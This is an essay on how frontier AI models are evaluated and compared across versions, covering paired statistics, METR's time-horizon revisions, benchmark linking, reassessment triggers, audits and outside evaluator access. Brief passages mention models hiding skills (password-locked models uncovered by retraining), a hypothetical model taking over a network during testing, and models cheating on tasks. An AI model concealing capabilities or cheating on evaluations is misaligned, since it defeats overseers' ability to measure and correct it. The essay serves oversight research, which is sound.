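Suppose Larch 2 solved 60% of a coding benchmark with the old harness and Larch 3 solves 70% with a new one. The evaluator runs Larch 2 with the new harness and gets 67%, so seven of the ten points come from the harness and three from the model. Running Larch 3 with the old harness is also worthwhile. If it scores 62%, it is slightly better than Larch 2 with either harness. If it scores 55%, it is better with the new harness but worse with the old one, and no single figure describes its improvement.

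A small change in the mix of items can move every score. NIST found that the chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond, a science benchmark, were particularly difficult for the 22 models it analysed. A new edition with fewer chemistry questions would raise most models' scores even if no model had improved.

### Pairing the results

Suppose two versions of a model answer the same 200 items. The old version scores 60% and the new one 66%. The new version gets 20 items right that the old one got wrong, and misses 8 that the old one got right.

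Someone who has only the two percentages has to treat them as independent samples. The standard error of the difference is then

√(0.60 × 0.40/200 + 0.66 × 0.34/200) = 4.8 points

and the 95% interval is 6 ± 9.4 points, which includes zero. This calculation allows for the possibility that one version happened to get easier questions. But both versions had the same questions, so the evaluator can compare them item by item. With g items gained, l items lost and n items in total, the standard error is

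√(((g + l)/n − ((g − l)/n)²) / n) = √((0.14 − 0.0036)/200) = 2.6 points

The interval shrinks to 6 ± 5.1 points, so the improvement is now distinguishable from chance. An exact test leads to the same conclusion. If gains and losses were equally likely, 28 changed items would split at least as unevenly as 20 to 8 only about 4% of the time.

The published percentages can't supply this result, because many combinations of gains and losses produce a 6-point rise:

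| Items gained | Items lost | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 6 ± 3.3 points |
| 20 | 8 | 6 ± 5.1 points |
| 53 | 41 | 6 ± 9.5 points |

In the last row, the two versions agree on items no more often than unrelated models would, so pairing doesn't help. A reader needs both versions' results for each item to know which row applies. A standard should require evaluators to keep these results and share them at least with authorised reviewers. If the benchmark is secret, evaluators can share just a table of item numbers and marks, which reveals nothing about the questions.

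Item-level results also show what the new version got worse at. If it fails eight items that the old version passed, the losses may be chance when the items are scattered across the benchmark, but they are worth investigating when all eight concern the same programming language. If the evaluator made several attempts at each item, the calculation uses the change in the share of attempts that succeeded on each item. Items that share a source need the clustered method, as they do for a single score.

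A bridging run needs enough items for the same reason. If switching the harness turns 11 failures into passes and 4 passes into failures on a shared set of 100 items, the shift is 7 ± 7.5 points. An evaluator who adjusts an old score by that shift adds uncertainty larger than the adjustment itself.

### Two revisions of METR's time horizons

METR (2026) changed both its benchmark and its protocol when it released Time Horizon 1.1 in January. The benchmark grew from 170 to 228 tasks. METR added 73, removed 15 and revised the description or the human time estimate of 53, leaving 102 tasks unchanged, less than half of the new set. It also replaced its own testing software, Vivaria, with Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK's AI Security Institute.

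METR then did what few publishers do and ran several models under old and new conditions. For three of them it published all four combinations, here as time horizons in minutes:

| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

For o3, the new tasks mattered more than the new software. On the old tasks, its intervals run from 49 to 171 minutes with Vivaria and from 39 to 150 with Inspect. Alone, these intervals are too wide to show much about the software's effect. But when METR paired the results by task, it found that o3 and GPT-4o had scored significantly higher with Vivaria. METR took this as reasonable evidence that the two models were somewhat sensitive to the harness and its prompts.

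The revision lowered the horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 by 55% and 11%. A reader therefore cannot convert old horizons into new ones with a single factor. Because estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones, progress also looked faster, with the estimated doubling time since 2023 falling from 165 to 131 days. METR attributes the change in trend to new tasks that probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

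METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models. Some of the others were no longer available, and the rest would have needed major changes to the harness or had been too far from the frontier to affect the trend. For GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, it used the old estimates in the new long-run trend and marked them as such. The doubling time since 2019 was 196 days in both versions, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it appears because both versions use the same estimates for the earliest models. Most new estimates also fell within the old confidence intervals. METR was careful about this result too, because those intervals describe what would happen with an entirely new set of tasks, and the two sets overlap.

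The second revision, in March, changed only the analysis. METR estimates a horizon by fitting a curve to a model's successes and failures:

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here P is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the 50% time horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. As METR (2026) explained in a post on modelling assumptions, the fitting program had included a penalty on large values of β, which made every curve slightly too flat. A strong model succeeds at most of the tasks in the suite, so its curve falls to 50% only near the longest ones, and a flatter curve reaches 50% at a larger value of t. The penalty therefore made strong models' horizons too long, and it tended to make weak models' horizons too short.

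Removing the penalty cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.6 went from about 14.5 hours to about 12, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Comparing the February figure with a newer model's corrected 13 hours would have made the newer model look worse.

The same post shows how much a comparison can depend on a few easy items. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled. The better results on short tasks made the curve steeper, so it reached 50% at a shorter task length. A new version that is more reliable on simple tasks could therefore get a lower headline figure, so evaluators should check the raw success rates before they report a decline.

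Leaving out the public tasks cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, to about 7 hours, whereas most models' horizons changed by 5% to 10%. METR traced the difference to a few machine-learning tasks from a public set called RE-Bench. On one of them, the success rate rose from 0% for Opus 4.5 to 100% for Opus 4.6. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR considers the scores legitimate. Even so, a few tasks can account for a large part of a measured improvement.

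METR handled the old numbers well. Its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, offers both versions of the horizons, links to the analysis code and raw data, and lists the March correction in a dated log. But in the log entry METR says only that a mistake "affected our measurements", so readers have to look elsewhere to learn by how much. An entry with the old and new value for each model would have been more useful.

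Public data also let outsiders try other analyses. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, examined the human completion times, which METR treats as exact. An error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. This is because an error that doubles all the human times also doubles every model's horizon, so the ratio between two models stays the same.

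Comparisons between versions can therefore be more trustworthy than the scores themselves, as long as the error affects both versions equally. ErnestScribbler describes an error that might affect them unequally. If METR's more skilled testers did the harder tasks, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short, and recent models' horizons would come out too low compared with those of older models.

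METR changed its test again in November, when it published Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Longer tasks should help measure models that had reached the end of the old scale, but open-ended tasks may test a different ability as well as being harder.

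### Indexes that change

Artificial Analysis took a different approach to its index, numbering each version and publishing its September table of leading models on version 4.3. Readers can safely compare models within that table, but not with scores from older articles that used an earlier version. Astra, for example, scored 61 on an earlier version and 53 on version 4.3. A new model that scored 57 on version 4.3 would look four points worse than Astra if a reader used the older score, although it is four points ahead on the same version. Subtracting eight points from all old scores would not solve the problem, because a model that is unusually good at whatever the new version left out will have dropped further than Astra did.

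Epoch AI estimates the scores of all models in its Epoch Capabilities Index together, so a new benchmark result for one model can slightly change the score of another that nobody has retested. This method uses all the evidence, but a score is incomplete without its date, and scores published in different months may not be comparable. A publisher that re-estimates past scores should keep a dated copy of every edition.

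### Putting different tests on one scale

Epoch's index rests on a method that Ho and colleagues describe in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025). They apply item response theory to whole benchmarks instead of single items:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A computer finds the values that best fit all the published scores at once. Researchers can then compare two models even if no one has tested both on the same benchmark.

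A small example shows how. To keep the arithmetic simple, α is 1 for both benchmarks and benchmark A has a difficulty of 0.

| Model | Benchmark A | Benchmark B | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 50% | not tested | 0 |
| Y | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| Z | not tested | 73% | 4 |

X's 50% on A gives it a capability of 0, and Y's 88% gives it a capability of 2. Since Y scores 27% on B, B must have a difficulty of 3. Z's 73% on B then corresponds to a capability of 4, and the formula predicts that Z would score 98% on A.

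The estimate of Z's capability depends on Y because Y is the only model linking the two benchmarks. If A's questions were in Y's training data and raised its score from 73% to 88%, then Y's capability is actually 1, B's difficulty is 2 and Z's capability drops to 3. With twenty linking models, one bad score would matter much less. A single linking model also isn't enough to estimate B's steepness, which the example assumed. Estimating both difficulty and steepness takes at least two linking models with different scores, and checking those estimates takes more than two.

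The linking scores also have to be informative. When α is 1, going from 50% to 51% on a benchmark corresponds to a rise of 0.04 in capability, but going from 98% to 99% corresponds to a rise of 0.70. If the old benchmark is nearly solved by the time the new one appears, an error of one point in a linking model's score can distort the link between the two benchmarks. Evaluators should introduce a new benchmark while the old one still separates models, and run both for a while.

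The same difficulty arises when two editions of one benchmark share only a few items. Suppose the estimated difficulty of a shared item varies between editions with a standard deviation of 0.6, on a scale where α is 1. With three shared items, the link between the scales has a standard error of 0.6/√3, or 0.35, which is about 9 percentage points for a model that scores around 50%. With 36 shared items, the error falls to 0.1, or 2.5 points. If the editions have no items and no models in common, no calculation can link their scales. The link will also exaggerate new models' progress if they have seen the shared items in training, because those items will look easy for them.

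The method's main assumption is that one number describes a model's capability. A model trained mostly for programming may be strong in code and mediocre in chemistry, so its number will depend on which benchmarks people happened to run. The method also treats published scores as if they came from comparable protocols. These assumptions are tolerable for tracking general progress over several years, but not for deciding whether a particular model has crossed a threshold for biological weapons, because that ability can change differently from the average.

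The units are also somewhat arbitrary. Adding 1 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predicted scores unchanged, so Epoch fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Time horizons are measured in hours, but equal steps in human time need not be equally hard for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyses METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems with item response theory. It finds that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long hardly differ in difficulty for AI systems, while difficulty rises steadily with length outside that range. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold improvements.

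No statistical method can place an item on a difficulty scale if every model fails it, because the results don't show how far it is beyond the models' ability. In one of METR's new tests, models designed AI evaluations and METR's staff judged whether they were useful. The staff found none useful, which clearly shows that today's models fail the test, but the results cannot be used to rank the models or connect them to an older scale.

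### One name, several models

All these comparisons depend on a name referring to one model. Developers often sell a model under a general name and then change what the name refers to, sometimes without telling customers. The new version may have different weights, but changes to the hidden instructions, filters or numerical precision can also alter a score.

METR's data on GPT-4 show why the exact version matters. On the old task set, the 0314 snapshot had a time horizon of 5.4 minutes and the 1106 snapshot had one of 8.5 minutes, a rise of 57%. On the new set, their time horizons were 3.5 and 3.6 minutes. Someone who saw only "GPT-4" could not have made either comparison. The second comparison also isn't purely between snapshots, because METR ran the earlier snapshot with Vivaria, before it was withdrawn, and the later one with Inspect.

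Evaluators should test a dated snapshot of a model and report the snapshot's full name. Reuel and colleagues' Evaluation Cards include a field for whether a model is still maintained, withdrawn or superseded, but developers fill it in voluntarily. A standard could require developers to publish a dated log of every change that might affect the behaviour of a model on sale, including changes to filters and instructions.

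Where no snapshot is available, an evaluator can watch for changes by repeating a fixed set of items, for example 100 items every week. With the within-item variance of 0.09 from the earlier example, two weekly scores will differ by up to 8.3 points in 95% of cases even if nothing has changed. Five attempts at each item reduce this to 3.7 points. At either threshold, weekly testing for a year would still produce two or three false alarms, so the evaluator should repeat the test before reporting a silent update. The evaluator can confirm that the service has changed, but only the developer can say which part of it changed.

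### When an update needs new tests

Developers update models too often to repeat every safety test each time, so their policies set conditions, or triggers, for a new assessment. The main ones differ in what they count:

| Document | What leads to a new assessment |
|---|---|
| EU Code | a material change in the model's abilities, tools, computing budget or use; a serious incident; findings that undermine earlier tests; for a developer's most capable models, a new report at least every six months, with exceptions |
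| OpenAI, version 2 | a new frontier model; a significant change in how customers can use an existing one; a smaller update with an unexpectedly large gain in ability |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (replaced) | a fourfold increase in effective compute; six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation |
| Anthropic, version 3.0 | a Risk Report every three to six months |
| Google, first version (replaced) | a sixfold increase in effective compute; three months of progress in fine-tuning |

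Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for better training methods. A trigger based on it has the advantage of being numerical, but it misses improvements that involve no training. Agents solve more cyber tasks with larger token budgets, so a developer that raises its customers' token limit may release new abilities without changing the model's weights. The EU Code explicitly covers that case. When a deliberate change triggers a new assessment, the Code also requires developers to finish the assessment before they release the change, which a fixed schedule alone would not ensure.

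The EU and OpenAI triggers are weak because they rely on words like "material" and "significant". Nobody can tell whether an update has materially changed a model's abilities without testing it, and the developer decides how thoroughly to test. A standard could solve this by requiring a short screening test for every update, with the results compared item by item with those of an earlier version. The developer would register a margin in advance, such as 5 points, and run the full assessment whenever the upper end of the interval for the difference exceeded it. An update with a difference of 1 ± 3 points would pass. The earlier example of 6 ± 5.1 would not, and neither would a difference of 1 ± 6, so a developer could not avoid the full assessment by making the screening test too small.

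The margin should depend on how close the last result was to the cut-off. A model whose upper bound is just under the cut-off, as in the guard-band example, has no room for even a small gain, so any update should lead to a full test. A model that scored 10% against a cut-off of 50% has plenty of room.

The screening test should compare each update with the last version that went through the full assessment. If the developer compares each update only with the one before, ten updates that each add 2 points may all pass, although the model has gained 20 points in total. The developer therefore needs to keep the fully assessed version's item-level results for as long as its successors are on sale.

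## Who can require a standard and who checks compliance

A developer can ignore any rule about screening tests or stored results unless someone has the power to impose it and someone can check that the developer complies. By late 2026, standards bodies, governments and companies had produced at least ten documents that bear on frontier AI evaluation:

| Document | Issuer and date | Scope | Status and force | What it asks for |
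|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 800-2 | NIST, January 2026 | automated benchmark tests of language models | initial public draft; voluntary | good practice in testing and reporting |
| Best-practice guide | International Network, July 2026 | automated tests by outside evaluators | published; voluntary | good practice in choosing and running tests |
| ISO/IEC 42119 series | ISO and IEC, in parts from 2025 | testing of AI systems in general | some parts published; voluntary unless a law or contract cites them | testing processes |
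| EU Code, Appendix 3 | European Commission, July 2025 | models with "systemic risk" | binds developers who sign; a way to show compliance with the AI Act | evaluation |
| SB 53 | California, September 2025 | large frontier developers | law, in force since January 2026 | publication |
| RAISE Act | New York, December 2025 | large frontier developers | law, in effect from January 2027 | publication |
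| SB 813 | California, 2025–26 session | private bodies that verify AI safety | introduced as a bill in 2025 | state approval of those bodies |
| AB 1405 | California, 2025–26 session | AI auditors | introduced as a bill in 2025 | registration of auditors |
| SB 315 | Illinois, 2025–26 session | large frontier developers | state legislation | independent audit |
| White House Accord | White House and six companies, September 2026 | companies' safety practices | voluntary pledge | monitoring, and an outside auditor or evaluator |

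None of them fixes a method by naming the benchmark, harness, budget and number of runs. The EU Code comes closest. As the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science points out, Appendix 3 requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means that a result is true of the test itself and does not come from a fault such as a broken grader. Two developers could meet all three requirements with different harnesses and budgets, and the Code sets no limit on how far a second laboratory's score may differ from the first.

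SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk. They must also disclose to what extent outside evaluators were involved, and a developer that involved none can comply by saying so.

NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, published after companies signed the Accord, reported that no law requires outside evaluation and that the EU only recommends it. Developers who sign the EU Code commit to independent evaluation, with exceptions, but signing is voluntary. Illinois SB 315 provides for independent audits, which differ from evaluations because an auditor can establish whether a company followed its own framework without testing the model. The Accord allows either an audit or an evaluation, since the companies promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator".

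### How voluntary guidance becomes binding

NIST's draft is voluntary, and its comment period closed on 31 March 2026. The Network's July guide builds on the draft, and NIST reported in February that the Network's preliminary consensus reflected many of NIST's own efforts. Agreement between the draft and the guide is therefore weak evidence that separate groups of experts reached the same view.

A law can give such guidance some force by referring to it. SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to describe how the company approaches incorporating national and international standards. The company may still depart from a standard, but it has to explain its approach publicly, and the state's attorney general can read the explanation.

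Government purchasing is a stronger way to require a standard. Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* gives two precedents from NIST's security publications. Federal contractors must implement the controls in SP 800-53 under the government's purchasing rules and its approval programme for cloud services, and certain contracts require SP 800-161, on supply-chain risk. These precedents apply only partly to AI evaluation, because compliance with an instruction such as "choose a benchmark that fits the objective" is much more open to dispute than whether a company disables the accounts of former staff.

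A purchasing clause also doesn't have to follow a common standard. In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which buys for the US government, published a draft clause that would give agencies the right to evaluate the AI systems they buy. According to FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments*, the tests would cover bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and other factors that the government determines, so a supplier could not know from the list what it would have to pass.

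Governments can also negotiate access to models. Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, reported that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let the US government's testing centre assess their models before and after release. The centre had by then completed more than 40 evaluations. These agreements let officials test unreleased models, which no published standard does, but they cover only the companies that sign.

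### Four kinds of check

Suppose the developer of Larch 2, the invented model from the earlier examples, announces that it has followed a standard. If nobody else checks, this is a self-declaration. It takes little effort, and it has some credibility where the law punishes false statements, as SB 53 does for materially misleading claims about catastrophic risk. But a developer can be honestly mistaken about whether its harness was adequate.

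In a third-party evaluation, an outside team runs its own tests on the model. The team may get Larch 2 to take over a network when the developer's own team never did. It is less likely to discover that the developer ran a test three times and reported only the best result.

An auditor can check whether a company did what it claimed by examining records and interviewing staff. Audits are weaker at judging the quality of the test, because a company can follow a poor protocol exactly and keep perfect records.

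Accreditation is a check on evaluators and auditors. A recognised body examines whether a laboratory has competent staff, sound methods and proper records before customers rely on its results. ISO/IEC 17025 sets such requirements for testing laboratories in general. California's AB 1405 would do less, since it would register auditors without establishing that they are competent. Accreditation for frontier AI testing will probably come last, because an accrediting body needs agreed methods to judge a laboratory by.

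All four checks can succeed without changing anything. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November 2026 study from Harvard, collected 1,120 findings from 449 outside evaluation reports on frontier models. Of these, 211 were adverse findings that concerned an identifiable model or developer and might count as safety hazards under developers' own frameworks, and 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. For 154 of the 179, or 86%, the researchers found no specific and proportionate public response from the developer, such as a new safeguard credited to the finding. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case involved binding action.

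The 86% figure overstates inaction to an unknown degree, because it counts companies that fixed the problem quietly or without crediting the evaluator as not having responded. Neither the researchers nor readers can tell a quiet fix from no fix. A standard could solve this problem with little extra work by requiring developers to answer each significant finding in writing by a deadline, even if only to say they disagree.

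### How much the evaluator can see

The EU Code entitles outside evaluators to "appropriate" access without specifying what that means. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three access levels:

| Level | What the evaluator gets | When it might be enough |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | prompts and answers only, with minimal information about the model | a minor update, or a model with low systemic risk |
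| AL2 | some of the model's internals, with substantial information | a significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | full access, including the ability to retrain the model, with comprehensive information | a step change in capability, or a release that depends on the result |

With AL2 access, an evaluator can see the probability the model gives to each answer, which makes a multiple-choice score less noisy. With AL3 access, an evaluator could retrain the model to check for a suspected hidden skill, a method that worked on password-locked models.

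Charnock and colleagues believe that the three levels correspond to three phrases in the Code, which accepts "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" processes as appropriate. If they are right, a developer could satisfy the Code with AL1, since the phrases are alternatives. A standard would have to specify which level each type of claim requires. Prompts and answers may be enough to show that a model can do something dangerous, but showing that it can't requires more access.

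Evaluators also have limited time. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. NPR reported that OpenAI and SecureBio agreed on five business days for GPT-6 Astra, but SecureBio received four. SecureBio had already reduced the scope of its assessment. According to AEF-1, a set of minimum operating conditions that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Four days may be enough to run existing question sets, but probably not enough to find a harness fault, fix it and repeat the run.

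### How far a reader can rely on an audit

Access levels describe one evaluator's view of one model. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, rate something broader, namely how much a reader has to take on trust when an auditor reports on a company. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

| Level | What the auditor does | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | audits a particular system for a limited time, relying heavily on information from the company | the peak of current practice; recommended baseline for frontier AI |
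| AAL-2 | sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and considers risks across the company | recommended near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | takes fewer assumptions for granted and covers more of the company's systems and processes | not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | verifies continuously and can rule out material deception by the company | not yet feasible |

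A company could give its auditors a weaker snapshot of a model than the one it plans to sell. An AAL-1 auditor might well accept the company's word that the two are the same. An AAL-2 auditor could compare training records and talk to staff, but a determined company might still deceive either auditor. Only AAL-4 is meant to rule out such deception, and no auditor can provide that assurance today, so a law requiring it could not be met.

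In the meantime, the levels would make reports easier to read. "Independently audited" could describe a week with one product or several months inside the company, and readers could tell which from the level. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to look beyond released models, because a company can cause harm with a model it uses only internally, or have one stolen. Each finding should include the assumptions it depends on and lapse when they no longer hold, which could be soon for a model whose filters change every month.

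### Where developers and evaluators disagree

OpenAI's playbook for third-party evaluations is a fair example of what a leading developer will accept. In it, OpenAI calls for future standards to require a description of the claim, the tasks, the tested system, the budget, the elicitation and the checks on validity. Few evaluators would object to that list. OpenAI also gives evaluators guidance on getting the best performance from its models, and records of the models' reasoning when they need them.

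The evaluators' demands are in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed this open letter in September, after several companies had called for outside evaluators to work inside them. The letter is mostly about power:

| Issue | OpenAI's playbook | AI Evaluator Forum's letter |
|---|---|---|
| Access | guidance and reasoning records | the same systems, data, tools and rooms as senior staff doing comparable work |
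| Withholding | "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns" | time-limited redaction, only for a list of critical interests |
| Editorial control | not covered | the evaluator's alone |
| Money | not covered | no payment that depends on the findings; no other significant business with the company |
| Unwelcome findings | not covered | protection against lawsuits and loss of funding |
| Company's board | not covered | prompt and unfiltered contact |

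The playbook is about how to test, so the fact that it doesn't mention money doesn't prove that OpenAI rejects the letter's terms. Its exception for confidentiality does differ from those terms. The exception has no time limit or list of protected interests, so a company could use it to remove a fact that is merely embarrassing. The letter allows redaction for intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety, though people could still dispute what counts as intellectual property.

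The letter's condition on other business would exclude some likely candidates. In mid-September, Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company with employee-like access. Accenture also has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to companies, according to NPR, and a critical report could put that business at risk. NPR reported that neither company addressed the potential conflict in its press release.

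Non-profit evaluators also have conflicts of interest. METR disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of AI products give it a reason to stay on good terms with the developers, and that some staff on the project have close personal relationships with developers' employees. Robin Bloomfield, who founded a firm that assesses safety-critical systems, told NPR that anyone with the necessary expertise has probably crossed paths with the industry. Because there are only a few dozen evaluation organisations in the world, a rule that excluded every personal tie might leave nobody qualified. Banning payment for favourable results would not harm the field. For ties between these extremes, the realistic safeguards are disclosure and a second evaluator with different ties, and the letter asks for both.

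Evaluators also have an interest in the outcome, since mandatory evaluation would bring them work. The evidence for stricter rules comes from a small group of people. Stephen Casper, for example, co-wrote the Belfer Center study, the paper on access levels and the one on assurance levels, and signed the letter. This overlap doesn't make the arguments wrong, but it means the four documents don't support them independently.

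### Is it too early for binding rules?

Some of the best evidence against binding rules comes from evaluators. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that nobody has worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively, and that each step from a model to a system to several interacting agents adds sources of variation. AISI reports that members of the International Network agree that whole AI systems need to be tested but have not settled on how to do it. The Network's guide leaves out agents, safeguards, propensity, human uplift and the interpretation of results, which make up most of what people need to make a safety decision. If a law had named SWE-Bench Pro in February 2026, when OpenAI recommended it, by July that law would have required developers to use a benchmark with about 30% of its public tasks broken.

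This argument is convincing against writing methods into law, but much weaker against a duty to report. Evaluators can record which harness they used, how often the model refused and how many attempts are missing from the results even while the science is immature, and it will mature faster if other researchers can see this information. Today's results also have some value. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on loss of control, doubts that results reveal much outside the tested settings, but he considers the evidence strong that current models don't cheat on tasks to pursue some very long-term goal.

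A second worry is that developers will train to the test. Max Fenkell of Scale AI told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, and a legal requirement would give developers another reason to let this happen. The usual response is to keep the test items secret, as NIST does in its sequestered tests, which it expects to grow to hundreds of tasks and datasets, according to its *AI Technology Evaluation Overview & Road Map*. Secrecy prevents a model from learning the answers, but a developer who knows the type of task can still train for it and neglect others. A standard that sets out how to choose, protect and replace benchmarks, without naming any, gives developers less to train for, though they could still concentrate on the risks it lists.

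### Paperwork, cost and secrecy

Brundage and colleagues support audits but warn that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise". A safety team with ten days before a release might spend them completing forms instead of following up a strange result. The team might also complete the forms correctly for a test that measures the wrong thing. Civil-rights groups made that argument to NIST in the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026). The Alliance had applied the draft guidance to test for racial steering in language models that recommend houses. It concluded that the highest-stakes decision is what to measure, and that a well-executed evaluation can miss the harms that matter most. People reading the raw data also found hallucinations and faulty prompts that the Alliance's automated scoring had missed.

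NFHA asked NIST to explicitly require testing for discrimination, because evaluators who are free to choose what they test may never check for it. A standard can set requirements and still leave room for judgement if evaluators must give reasons as well as fill in entries, for instance by explaining why a benchmark is relevant to the claim and recording what a dissenting assessor thought. Brundage and colleagues would also let auditors define their own metrics instead of validating the ones a company picked. Someone competent still has to read the reasons, and a regulator without such staff will end up checking only that the entries are filled in.

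Much of the cost of compliance is fixed, so it weighs more heavily on small firms. A $500,000 audit is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million a year and 10% for one that earns $5 million. Costs also rise with the assurance level. SB 53 places its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. This spares start-ups but uses size as a stand-in for danger, and a small company could release a model that is good at designing pathogens. A fairer rule would require a basic report from every frontier developer, which costs little if the team kept its records, and reserve audits and testing by a second laboratory for models near a threshold. A small company with a dangerous model would still face a large bill, though public funding or a government laboratory could cover part of it. If neither is available, the company should still pay, because the model's danger matters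 more than the company's size.

The last objection is that outsiders increase the risk of leaks. An evaluator who can retrain a model and study its filters learns how to defeat those filters, and one who works for several developers may unintentionally carry technical knowledge between them. Even the answer probabilities provided at AL2 can reveal a model's size and architecture. Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage these risks with measures from other industries, such as expiring accounts, on-site reading rooms, and interfaces that let evaluators analyze a model without receiving a copy. Those measures take staff time, and some of the newer privacy tools are still too slow or awkward to use at scale. Where the remaining risk is too great, a standard can restrict who sees the material, provided that at least one person outside the company still has access.

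### Reports first, methods later

These objections apply much more strongly to compulsory methods than to compulsory reports, which suggests requiring reports first and methods later. A legislature could require developers to publish the claim, the conditions, the uncertainty and the omissions now, and let evaluators choose the tests until the field agrees on better ones. ISED calls good reporting a prerequisite for meaningful oversight, and OpenAI and the evaluators already agree on most of what a report should contain.

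Requiring a report doesn't oblige anyone to do better. A developer could disclose that it tried one prompt, with a small budget and no outside evaluator, and still comply. Publicity may shame some companies into improving, but the Belfer Center's figures give little reason to count on it. A reporting law would therefore need at least two duties with consequences attached, neither of which depends on a particular test. One is to respond to significant findings, and the other is to treat a result as undecided when the report lacks the evidence to rule out a danger.

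When methods become firm enough to require, the legislature must choose how to cite them. If a statute cites version 1.2 of a standard, developers must follow that version until legislators amend the law, even if it contains errors. If the statute cites "the latest version", a standards committee on which developers may sit can change their legal duties without a vote by the legislature. A regulator could instead adopt each new version by public notice, after a short period for objections, and suspend a faulty requirement at once. A regulator with this power could have dropped SWE-Bench Pro in the same month OpenAI did.
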